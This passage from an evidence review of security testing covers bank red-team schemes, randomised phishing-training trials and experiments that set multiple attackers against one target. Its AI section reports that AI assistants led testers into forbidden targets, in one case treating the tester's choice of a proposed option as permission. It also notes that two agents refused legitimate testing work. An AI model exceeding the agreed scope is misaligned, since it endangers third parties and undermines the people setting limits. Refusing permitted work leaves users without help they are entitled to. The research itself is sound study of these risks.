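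The regulators could settle much of this with data they probably already have. CBEST is more than ten years old, and the Bank of England's 2025 advice to hire a different company from the one that ran the previous test implies that at least some firms have been tested more than once. The regulators could measure whether a firm had learned by checking what share of its old findings reappear in its next test. They could see whether the lessons had reached other firms by comparing firms first tested this year with firms first tested five years ago.

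Before 2023, firms that hadn't taken part had little chance to learn from the results. The FCA described that year's report as the first that the regulators had published in full, and the law firm Linklaters (2023) wrote that only the participants had received the results before then. Publication was worthwhile, but it probably won't solve the problem by itself, because most banks had long known that they shouldn't keep passwords in spreadsheets.

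### No count of later incidents

The Bank of England calls CBEST a "highly effective regulatory assessment tool", but the Bank helps run the scheme. None of its three yearly reports measures whether tested firms later suffer fewer or less costly incidents, and neither does the ECB's guide. The Bank's reports also don't give the share of findings that firms have fixed, although the Pentagon's auditors published a figure of this kind in 2012. The reports are good evidence that red teams find serious weaknesses in large, closely regulated firms with plenty of money for security, but not that the tests have made those firms safer.

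European authorities could use the three-year testing cycle to find out whether the tests improve security. They are unlikely to test every firm in the same year, so they could choose the order by lottery, as CISA could with its waiting list, and compare the tested firms with those still waiting. Serious incidents are rare and there are few firms, so the comparison would probably have to rely on more common events, for example by measuring how quickly firms notice minor intrusions.

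Compulsory testing has removed the bias of relying on volunteers, since a large European bank can't avoid a test just because its managers fear the result. The law mostly leaves out small banks, so the results provide little evidence about them. In Britain, regulators also choose some firms based on current regulatory concerns or after an incident, so the 13 firms tested in 2025 are not a random sample even of large firms.

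### Secrecy and candour

There are good reasons to keep the details of these tests secret. A criminal could use a report that explains how to reach a bank's payment system, or a regulator's collection of such reports, so banks remove technical details from the reports they send to regulators. A bank's managers will also discuss a failure more openly with a supervisor if they expect the discussion to stay confidential.

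Secrecy also makes it easier for a bank to tone down a report before the supervisor sees it. To prevent this, the British regulators ask banks to include a contract clause that lets the regulators demand every draft as well as the final version. Supervisors can then question the removal of any serious finding between drafts.

None of these reasons applies to yearly totals like those that CISA could publish. If defenders had detected only 3 of 13 red teams, for instance, publishing that figure would be more useful than another warning about poorly adjusted monitoring. European authorities will soon have the records to compile such totals, because the rules require each bank to give its authority a summary of every DORA test, listing the goals the red team reached and missed, the help it received and any detections. The rules don't require anyone to publish the totals.

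### A test that banks would like to pass

A bank has reasons to want a good result, even though the Bank of England states that CBEST is "not a pass/fail test" and the European Central Bank wants a test to teach a bank about its strengths and weaknesses as well as to satisfy the law. Every finding means more work that a supervisor will monitor, and British supervisors use the results to judge the bank's security.

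To try to reduce this pressure, the European rules say that authorities are "strongly encouraged" to keep their test managers from supervising the same bank during the test, unless the authorities lack staff or expertise. This may help the trusted agents speak frankly during the attack, for example about something the defenders have missed. The bank's supervisors still receive the findings and the repair plan afterwards, which they need in order to follow the repairs.

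According to the British guide, a bank might cheat by leaving its weakest systems out of the test, warning the SOC, altering the reports, or pressing the red team for a favourable conclusion. Leaving out systems is the hardest to get away with, since the regulators choose the services and discuss the systems with the bank. In the EU, the bank first chooses which functions to test, but it must explain why it has left out any critical function, and the authority must approve the list.

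Warnings to the SOC are harder to prevent. The trusted agents know about the test months before the attack begins, and a hint to the night shift to be especially careful would leave little trace. The bank can also use those months to fix weaknesses in the systems under test, which improves security but makes those systems look better than the rest of the bank.

Companies that carry out CBEST tests must report any manipulation they suspect, but they have an incentive not to, because the bank chose them, pays them and may hire them again. Using a different company for each test weakens this incentive and stops defenders from learning one team's habits. The British regulators strongly encourage banks to do this and will question those that don't.

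In the European Union, the largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always hire outside red teams. Other firms can use their own employees if the authority agrees, but they must hire an outside team for every third test. With one test every three years, such a firm might face outside attackers only once in nine years. An outside company must still supply the threat intelligence for every test. However, employees who attack their own firm may share its blind spots, and they have to keep working with the people whose mistakes they report.

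A head of security also has less reason to arrange an easy test when the board can't refuse the test and supervisors expect findings. A report with no findings should make the supervisors suspicious. The yearly CBEST reports don't show whether any test has produced such a report, or how many times a company has reported a bank for manipulation.

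## Randomised trials of simulated phishing

None of the evidence on CISA's targets, military commands or banks includes a randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't separate the exercises' effects from what would have happened anyway. Much better evidence exists on phishing, which red teams often use to get in. Phishing means sending deceptive emails that lead people to click on a link, open a file or give away a password. Many organisations also run simulated phishing by itself, sending harmless fakes to their staff and recording who clicks. Sending different emails to randomly chosen employees is cheap, so researchers have run trials on more than 10,000 people at a time.

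Companies use simulated phishing to measure how many employees an attacker would fool and to train them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats "what the simulation is for" as central to the simulation's design. Most of the trials test the training. Their results may not apply to a whole red-team exercise, because that exercise informs a few specialists who can change the network, while phishing training goes to thousands of employees, such as nurses and clerks, whose main work is not security.

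### Training people who click

The usual method is "embedded" training, in which anyone who clicks on a link in a fake email lands on a page that explains the mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed a trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. In each of eight months in 2023, the organisation sent its employees a fake email based on one of ten cover stories. The data cover 19,789 people in five randomly assigned groups. After a click, four groups saw different training pages, which were static or interactive and either gave general advice or discussed the email that the person had clicked on. The control group saw only an error message. Subgroups received the cover stories in different orders, so that fewer clicks on an easily spotted email late in the trial would not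 be mistaken for learning.

The trained groups clicked less than the control group, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points, on a click rate of about 14 per cent. If an attacker emails 20 people who each have the average chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent without the training and 92 per cent with it.

Small differences in click rates still matter when there are many emails. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the organisation receives about 30 million emails a month, and roughly 15,000 malicious ones could get past even very good filters. If staff clicked on these as often as on the simulated phishing emails, the training would prevent about 250 clicks a month and leave about 1,800.

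The 1.7-point difference also understates the training pages' effect on the people who saw them, because only people who clicked got any training and 44 per cent of staff never clicked. If a third of staff had seen a page before the average test, and the training affected nobody else, the difference among those who had seen one would be about 5 points. But a company that buys embedded training for its whole workforce should expect a difference of about 1.7 points.

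People closed the training page immediately in 37 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the type of page, and completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on later simulated phishing emails than those who had not. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish the training. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better afterwards. But answering a series of questions takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so the people who finished the interactive version may have been more careful than those who finished the static one.

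The organisation's compulsory yearly security course made no visible difference either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison is weaker because everyone had to take the course, so a lasting benefit would not show up as a difference between the two groups.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial with a worse result. It followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, and each received eight fake emails. A randomly chosen half saw a training page if they fell for one. The employees in this half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and were 27 per cent more likely to go on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

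The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43 per cent said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the page had stopped a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire. The evidence that the page increased clicks is stronger, because the company assigned the groups at random. However, the San Diego trial suggests that such training doesn't usually do harm.

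### Is a reminder enough?

A trial at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had much more favourable results. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned units of the ministry, with 10,929 employees in all, to four groups. In the control group, 22 per cent of people gave away their password in response to a fake email. The rate was 8 percentage points lower among those who had received another fake email 40 days earlier, and 6 points lower among those who had received three emails with advice about phishing. Combining the two methods worked no better than the earlier fake email alone.

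The ministry sent an explanation on the same day to everyone who received the first fake email, including people who hadn't clicked. In San Diego, most employees got no training in any given month, which could explain some of the difference between the results. But the ministry's second fake email also resembled its first, so some employees may have learned to recognise that particular email. The researchers tested people only once afterwards, and the benefit may have faded by the spring.

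A later trial supports the idea that training works mainly as a reminder. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company. Those who saw training material after a mistake did better than a control group, but so did those who got only a warning about the consequences of further mistakes. Delaying the training until the next day worked equally well, and rewards for reporting phishing did not help. Requiring the most susceptible people to complete the training made no significant difference. If the benefit comes from the reminder, a company could send everyone a two-line email instead of paying for the course, though a six-week trial can't show how often it would have to repeat the reminder.

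### Training before the test

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned employees to a video course with a quiz, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training until after the trial. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the trial received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training period. Trained employees were slightly more likely than untrained ones to click (10.5 against 9.8 per cent) and to report the email (9.7 against 8.9 per cent), but neither difference was statistically significant.

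The title overstates this result. The control group had only 462 people, because the firm had to train most of its staff that year to comply with regulations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on clicks runs from a reduction of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego, though a reduction of 5 or 10 points is very unlikely.

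The training may also have helped with the most convincing emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable on hard lures than on easier ones. If the firm spread the lures evenly, this estimate depends on only about 170 untrained people who received a hard one, so the effect is worth testing again with a larger control group.

This trial gives good reason not to rely on such early signs. An earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), stated that interactive training had increased reporting by 37 per cent, based on about 4,000 people. In the full sample, the increase was about 11 per cent and could easily have been due to chance.

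| Trial | Employees | Training | Result without training | Result with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baillon and colleagues | 10,929 | One earlier fake, explained to all recipients | 22% gave a password | 14% gave a password |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | Page after a mistake | About 5% clicked | About 6% clicked |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Page after a click | About 14% clicked | About 12% clicked |
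| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Compulsory course | 9.8% clicked | 10.5% clicked |

Each row compares people who received the same set of emails. Results are not comparable across rows because the companies used different lures.

### How one workforce can have two click rates

Suppose Harrow Freight, the invented haulage company, has 500 employees. In January it sends them a well-written email about a change to their holiday allowance, and 100 of them click. In December it sends a badly spelled request to reset a password, and 10 click. The click rate has fallen from 20 to 2 per cent, which the head of training reports as a 90 per cent improvement. But the December email may have been easier to recognise as phishing, and Harrow might have got the same two rates if it had sent both emails in January.

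To find out whether its staff have improved, Harrow could randomly split them in half. In January one half gets the holiday email and the other the password email, and in December they swap. If nobody has learned anything, the average will be about 11 per cent both times. Harrow would still need an untrained group to find out whether training had caused any improvement, since staff might also have read about phishing in the news.

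Click rates vary even more between real lures than between Harrow's. In San Diego, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on an email about resetting an Outlook password, and 30.8 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. The gap of 29 percentage points is 17 times the average effect of training. Rozema and Davis graded their lures in advance on a NIST scale that considers how many visible mistakes an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0 per cent of the emails rated easiest to detect, 8.7 per cent of the medium ones and 15.0 per cent of the hardest. A manager with a target click rate of 2 per cent can therefore probably reach it by choosing emails that are easier to detect.

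This is a reason to distrust the large improvements that training companies advertise. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports a claim by the training company KnowBe4 that organisations in Africa can reduce susceptibility by 79 per cent in a year. KnowBe4 analysed 42 million simulated emails worldwide, but a large sample doesn't correct for a change in the lures. With Harrow's two emails, a company could produce a 79 per cent fall by sending only the hard one at first and later sending the easy one 88 per cent of the time. KnowBe4 may not have changed its lures in this way, and some of the fall may be real. But Trent (2026), in *Security Awareness Training Has Failed and We Know It*, rightly objects that such figures come from self-selected customers and measure performance on the vendor's own tests.

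Academic studies can have the same problem. Researchers at Tel Aviv University concluded from experiments on about 5,000 employees that "simulated emails work", but Ho and colleagues point out that the study had no true control group, so it can't show whether employees improved or the later lures were weaker.

### Reporting matters more than clicks

Many defenders reply that clicks are the wrong measure. Adaptive Security, which sells training, argues that the speed of reporting matters as much as avoiding clicks, because a quick report gives security teams time to contain the attack. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which also recommends measuring reports and leaked passwords.

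The 15-month trial also supports the value of reporting. The company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages, and employees used it on about 9 per cent of the simulated phishing emails. They kept this up throughout the trial. About 10 per cent of these reports arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. In the last five months, employees' reports also revealed 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent 28,830 emails to the company. Software sorted most of the reports, and IT staff handled only one or two a day.

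Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The estimate of timing is slightly optimistic. If each report independently has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 57 per cent with 8 reports and 93 per cent with 25.

Somebody may already have clicked by the time the first report arrives. At the financial technology firm, the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 lures that drew both a report and a click. A late report is still useful if the defenders act on it. They can delete the remaining copies of the email and isolate the affected computer, as the water utility in CISA's 2026 exercise did within 20 minutes of an alert.

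Reporting is valuable, but these trials provide little evidence that simulated phishing teaches people to do it. The San Diego trial did not examine reporting, and training had no significant effect on reporting in the trial at the financial technology firm. In the 15-month trial, thanking people for correct reports seemed to encourage more reports. However, the comparison was partly circular, because people counted as having received this feedback only if they had already reported at least one malicious email.

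Simulated phishing could discourage reporting if companies punish employees who click. CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents. Defenders most need reports from employees who have just given away a password.

### Was the training just bad?

Training companies have also used the trials' disappointing results to argue that their competitors' courses are poor. In *Traditional phishing training doesn’t work* (2025), Phished welcomes the San Diego results as confirmation of what it had "been saying for years" and offers its own product as the answer.

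The trials did not use obviously bad training material, though nobody has tested every kind. The San Diego organisation tried four versions based on a leading vendor's pages. A specialist company designed the page for the 15-month trial according to published guidelines, and the financial technology firm used professional videos and exercises. If better writing or more interaction could produce a large improvement, at least one of these trials would probably have shown it. Individual lessons with a live teacher might work better, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, but would be expensive for 20,000 people.

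The vendors' own evidence is much weaker. NINJIO's *Study* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of employees who failed a simulated test did not repeat the mistake after personal coaching. In the 15-month trial, roughly 73 per cent of those who clicked and got no training never clicked again either. The two groups received different emails, so the comparison doesn't prove that the coaching was useless, but it does show that 70 per cent is weak evidence without a control group. A vendor as large as KnowBe4, whose analysis covered 64,000 organisations, could easily run a convincing trial by asking some of them to delay training for a random tenth of their staff.

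In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed ordinary records from 17 simulated campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020, without running a randomised trial. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Only people who clicked saw the training page, and they were more likely to click to begin with, so the difference between the two groups does not measure the page's effect. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

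They also found that repeat clicking largely disappeared after people saw pages that appealed to emotion or urged them to report phishing. In the university's records, each page went with one particular email, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the page. Using such pages is a promising idea to test in a randomised trial.

### What simulated phishing can measure

Simulated phishing can measure how exposed an organisation is even if it teaches people little, but a single test greatly underestimates that exposure. In San Diego, 9.7 per cent of staff clicked in the first month, but 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth month. In the 15-month trial, 32 per cent eventually clicked. A company also can't protect itself by closely watching a few gullible employees, because hundreds of people in San Diego avoided seven simulated phishing emails and then fell for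 the eighth.

After a few tests with realistic lures, a company knows that somebody will click, and it learns little from further campaigns. It would do better to reduce the damage a click can do. Ho and colleagues recommend physical security keys for logging in, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Warnings on suspicious emails also help. In the 15-month trial, employees who saw a short warning above the simulated phishing emails clicked 64 per cent less often than those who saw none, a far larger effect than any trial found for training. The true benefit may be smaller, because the company put these warnings only on simulated emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

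If a patient attacker will almost certainly get somebody to click, a red team that spends three weeks writing phishing emails may only confirm what the company already knew. Starting with an assumed breach would leave those weeks for testing whether the defenders notice the intruder and how far the intruder can get with one employee's account. The emails are still worth sending if the company wants to know whether anyone reports them and whether the SOC acts on the report.

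## Experiments that set several attackers against the same target

The result of a red-team exercise may depend heavily on who attacks, just as the choice of email often mattered more than the training in the phishing trials. An ordinary exercise can't show this because the organisation uses only one team. A few researchers have instead had several attackers work independently on the same target. These attackers mostly worked alone for a day or two, with no defenders trying to stop them, so the experiments resemble penetration tests more than full red-team exercises.

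### Ten professionals on one university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten security professionals and several AI systems attack a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 computers. They recruited the professionals through personal referrals, security communities and professional organisations. Each professional received $2,000, an ordinary student's account and four days of access, and agreed to work for about ten hours. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious activity they would normally have blocked.

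Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and more points for technical difficulty. The best tester scored 111.4 points from 13 valid findings, and the weakest scored 25.4 from 3. Skill may not explain the whole gap, because the winner had studied the university's public systems before receiving the official test machine. The ranking also depends on the scoring, which deliberately rewarded difficult attacks more than the industry usually does. The third-place tester would have won on severity alone, and a university that only wanted to know its worst problems might have preferred that tester's report.

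All ten testers found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system, so any one of them could have told the university that an intruder could get in. They agreed much less about where the weaknesses were. Matching the titles in the published list suggests that 41 of the 49 weaknesses they found were each reported by only one tester. Only two weaknesses appeared in most testers' reports.

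By the same matching, one tester found 6.9 weaknesses on average, a randomly chosen pair would have found 12.7, and a group of five 27.5. A second tester therefore added 5.8, almost as many as the first found. This supports the British regulators' advice that banks should change companies between tests, though the overlap was probably small partly because ten hours is very little time for 8,000 computers. With two weeks each, the ten testers would have repeated one another more often.

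### How many weaknesses did all ten miss?

The published list can be used to try the capture-recapture estimate on real testers. Two of them found 8 and 7 weaknesses, with 3 in common, so the corrected formula gives a total of (9 × 8)/4 − 1 = 17. That is too low, since the whole group found 49. Another two found 13 each, with none in common, which gives (14 × 14)/1 − 1 = 195. An organisation that hired two of these testers could have got either estimate.

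Larger groups give steadier results. The study's five odd-numbered testers found 27 distinct weaknesses and the five even-numbered testers found 28. Both groups found 6 of the same ones. The estimated total is (28 × 29)/7 − 1 = 115, which leaves 66 that nobody found. This division is typical, because the average overlap across all the ways of dividing ten people into two equal groups is also about 6.

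The estimate is probably still too low, because both groups found the easy weaknesses. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao allows for this by using only the weaknesses found by exactly one tester (41) or exactly two (4). It gives 49 + 0.9 × (41 × 40)/(2 × 5) = 197, where 0.9 is a correction for having ten testers. But this result depends heavily on the number found by exactly two testers. Two testers reported an outdated plug-in on a WordPress website, which the figures above count as two weaknesses. If they reported the same one, the estimate falls to 159.

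None of these totals is reliable, but they all suggest that ten professionals found less than half of the weaknesses. The AI systems reported at least six valid weaknesses that don't appear in any human tester's list, which is direct evidence that the people missed some. One was a file server that was open to anyone and, according to the AI system's report, was already hosting malware.

### An inner network that most testers never reached

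Every tester on the university network could tell whether an intruder could get in, but this is not always so. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical copies of a test network, which had an outer zone reachable from outside and three internal networks behind a firewall. The researchers paired testers with similar experience, then randomly chose one of each pair to work with an AI assistant.

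All 40 got into the outer zone. Of the 20 who worked without AI, only 3 found any weakness on an internal network. Scores among these 20 varied widely, with a median of 13 points and a maximum of 158, the highest in the experiment. A company that hired one of the 20 at random would have had an 85 per cent chance of getting a report with no internal weaknesses, even though other people could get through the same firewall in the same eight hours.

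Hiring more testers raises the chance that at least one gets through, but slowly. If each has an independent 15 per cent chance, three testers have a 39 per cent chance between them (1 − 0.85³), and it takes ten to reach 80 per cent. The 15 per cent estimate comes from only 20 people, so the true share of testers who would get through could be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. Whole teams probably differ less than individuals do, because a team combines several people's skills and a bank's red team has months instead of hours. No experiment has tested this by sending several complete red teams against one defended organisation.

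### Attackers' judgement of their own success

A red team's report usually includes its opinion of how secure the network is. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues tested such opinions in an experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers over two days. Each participant attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which looked like real computers when scanned but could not be broken into. They also told some participants with decoys, and some without, that there might be deception on the network.

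Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results for 123 of the participants. Those who faced no decoys and received no warning reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks, compared with 2.3 for those who faced decoys alone and 1.9 for those who faced decoys and were warned. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. Such early alarms would be very useful to a SOC, because legitimate users have no reason to contact a decoy and false alarms should therefore be rare.

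The warning did not help the attackers avoid the decoys. Warned attackers touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, perhaps because they went looking for the deception, while unwarned attackers took 21 minutes. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a later dissertation that re-examined the network traffic, also found that decoys work better when attackers know about deception. A warning without any decoys had no statistically significant effect.

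The participants' opinions of the network are more relevant to red-teaming in general. The 50 real computers were equally secure in every group, yet people who encountered decoys without a warning were as likely to call the network secure as insecure. Significantly fewer people called it secure in the group that had neither decoys nor a warning. One member of that group wrote, "I eventually pwned everything" (took it over). Someone who had encountered decoys wrote, "I don't really think there is too much that is actually exploitable."

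Participants also judged their own performance poorly. The group with neither decoys nor a warning made the most progress, yet 27 per cent of its members described the day mainly as a failure, compared with 24 per cent in the group with both, which made the least progress. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning gave people an excuse not to blame themselves. Some people used this excuse even when there were no decoys, and one reported that such a network "was filled with deception". *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that participants who thought deception was in use more often described themselves as confused, frustrated or unsure of their own abilities.

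An organisation should therefore give more weight to the record of what its red team did than to the team's opinion of the network. A red team that fails because of a fault in its own program may honestly report that the defences are good. The same caution applies to British banks' red teams' opinions about what they could have achieved with more time and money.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It had no human defenders, and participants had one day for a task that more than half of them normally spend at least a week on. The researchers compared the groups on many measures but, to save space, reported only the significant differences, some of which may be due to chance. In their discussion, they also call the reduction in stolen files significant, although their test narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055). The main result is more convincing because the decoys hindered people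 at every stage of the attack. *The Moonraker Study*, a smaller experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that deception stopped participants from completing a data theft.

### Starting from the most valuable systems

A better method might make results more consistent between attackers. In a doctoral dissertation, *Towards improved offensive security assessment using counter APT red teams*, Oakley (2019) proposes reversing the usual direction of testing. The organisation first names the systems it could not accept losing. The testers look for weaknesses in those systems, then work outwards along the routes an intruder could use to reach them. This goes further than an assumed breach, which normally starts from an ordinary employee's computer.

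Oakley writes in *Towards Improving APT Mitigation* that the weaknesses that expose critical data are often far from where an intruder first gets in. A team that starts outside may therefore run out of time before it reaches them. At Harrow Freight, testers who started from the dispatch system would soon ask who can log in to it, which would probably lead them to the exposed password file. But they would not learn whether anybody notices an intruder on the way in, so they might not discover the unread mailbox.

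Oakley concludes that an experiment and several case studies support the method. The experiment, which Oakley also describes in the book chapter *Validation* (2019), compared the recommendations that the two methods produced and then measured how well they reduced the threat. The chapter refers to a single "red team assessor", who made six recommendations by the ordinary method. One person per method is far too few, because a clear win for either method could easily have come from a difference between the two people. In the university study, all the professionals had the same instructions, yet in 17 of the 45 possible pairs one person scored at least twice as much as the other.

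Oakley also invented the method being tested. Case studies of real engagements can show that the method is practical, but not that it works better than the alternative. The idea is still reasonable, since CISA's team learned most about the water utility's internal weaknesses after staff had let the team in. Researchers could test the method properly by giving a few dozen professionals identical copies of a network, as in the decoy experiment, and randomly assigning which method each one uses.

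### Where AI agents now stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs the tools it needs and responds to the results. Agents working alone can now find more weaknesses in a day than most professionals do without AI. Professionals who use an AI assistant often get further into a network than agents alone or professionals without AI.

In the university study, Lin and colleagues tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs several others at once and a separate component checks their findings. The better of two ARTEMIS versions had 9 valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The other version, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, scored higher than five of the people. The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 scored higher than only two people when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, and lower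 than all ten in another agent. Two of the existing agents refused the task.

A larger share of ARTEMIS's reports than of the professionals' were false. In the university study, 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions were rejected, compared with 2 of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS and 5 of 11 from the other. ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, so it missed a critical weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. But it got into an old server that professionals had given up on because their browsers could not open its login page.

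Model fees were $59 an hour for the better version and $18 for the other, and Lin and colleagues put a professional's wage at about $60 an hour. At these rates, each valid finding cost about $66 with the better version, $30 with the other, and $87 with the professionals. But a researcher watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them. Including that person's time at $60 an hour would raise the cost to about $130 per finding for both versions, more than for the professionals. The agents are much cheaper only if they can run with little supervision or if one person can watch several.

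A more recent experiment by Yu and colleagues separated the effect of the AI assistant from differences between people. It also included one run in which the AI agent worked alone.

| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Found weaknesses on an internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
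| Attacked forbidden targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Actions against forbidden targets | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI found more and scored higher. The AI assistant's fees were only about 5 per cent of the testers' pay, which was roughly $150 each. Working alone, the agent collected weaknesses in the outer zone but never got through the firewall. People using the same model sometimes told it to abandon an unproductive target, which could lead to a way in.

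That one failed run is weak evidence of a limit on AI agents in general. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it rarely refused security work, and stronger models were available. Agents' results also vary from one run to the next, so Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, recommend repeated runs. Most of these researchers work for the security company Ethiack, but their advice is sound and applies equally to tests with human attackers.

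Other comparisons are less informative about real networks. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI security agents, only 12 per cent of the listed papers compare agents with people. Many of the other public results come from hacking competitions, which set puzzles with known solutions. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent called CAI came sixth among more than 1,200 teams in a 2025 competition and solved challenges 37 per cent faster than elite human teams. It also won $50,000 in a contest that *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes as open only to AI. CAI's developers say it did not match people's strategic reasoning.

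The attacks on forbidden targets are the most serious problem with using AI agents in red-team exercises. On a live network, such a target might be a hospital's equipment or another company's server. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the forbidden actions in the group with AI, but 11 of the other 16 also had at least one. All the testers had told the AI assistant which targets were allowed. In one case, the assistant proposed a forbidden network as the next step, then treated the tester's choice of that option as permission. Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers that block connections to targets outside the agreed list. In the university study, where someone watched the agents constantly, none left the permitted networks.

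AI assistance also creates more work for the people who check the results. Reviewers had to examine 411 claimed findings from the people with AI, about three times the 139 from those without. They rejected about a quarter of the first group's findings and about a fifth of the second's, so the reports from people with AI were only slightly less reliable. Finding more weaknesses is little help to an organisation that, like parts of the Pentagon, doesn't rank or repair the ones it already knows about.

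It is less clear that AI will reduce the differences between testers' blind spots. The group of people with AI found 104 weaknesses and the group without found 62. They had 46 in common, which makes 120 distinct weaknesses, and the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 140. With that total, only about 3 of the lone agent's 22 findings should have been new, but 8 were, which suggests a total nearer 190.

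The people with AI also tended to follow the same path. Of the 13 who reached an internal network, 12 first got in through the same application. Two of the three people who got there without AI used a route that worked for nobody with AI. People without AI also found 11 high-severity or critical weaknesses that the other group missed. Testers who work without AI may soon be hard to hire. Yu and colleagues separately surveyed 167 testers, nearly all of them apparently in China, and found that 95 per cent had used AI for this work in the past year. A company that hires two teams to get different views should ask which AI tools each team uses.

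## Whether tested organisations suffer fewer breaches

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of red-team exercises on the likelihood or cost of breaches, whether through a randomised trial or any other method. To run such a trial, a researcher could recruit similar organisations that all want an exercise, choose by lottery which get one now and which wait, and count later incidents the same way in both groups.

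One obstacle to a trial is the number of organisations it would need. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, 9.6 per cent of organisations reported a cyber incident in a year. If exercises halved that rate, a trial would need about 450 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If exercises reduced it by only 13 per cent, each group would need more than 8,000. Researchers can't easily arrange 8,000 red-team exercises, so the available evidence comes from comparing organisations that made their own choices about security.

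### Insurance questionnaires and claims

Marsh McLennan's clients answer hundreds of questions about their security. For the 2023 study, the company matched their answers to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including reports of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each security measure, it then divided the incident rate among organisations without the measure by the rate among those with it. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the measure had incidents twice as often.

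The highest ratio was 5.58, for tools that automatically enforce secure settings on a company's systems. But 96 per cent of organisations said they had such tools. Given the overall incident rate, the ratio implies that about 8 per cent of these organisations had an incident, compared with 45 per cent of the few without the tools. A company that lacks something nearly everyone else has probably lacks other protections too. Marsh McLennan looked at each measure in isolation, so the ratio may also reflect the effects of those other protections.

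Some of the other ratios are hard to believe. Organisations that required multifactor authentication for all administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. Yet *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites a study of Microsoft accounts in which this protection cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. Organisations that sent their staff fake phishing emails at least once a year were 43 per cent less likely to have an incident, although in the randomised trials such campaigns did little to stop people clicking. A favourable ratio for red-team exercises from the same method would therefore be weak evidence that they work.

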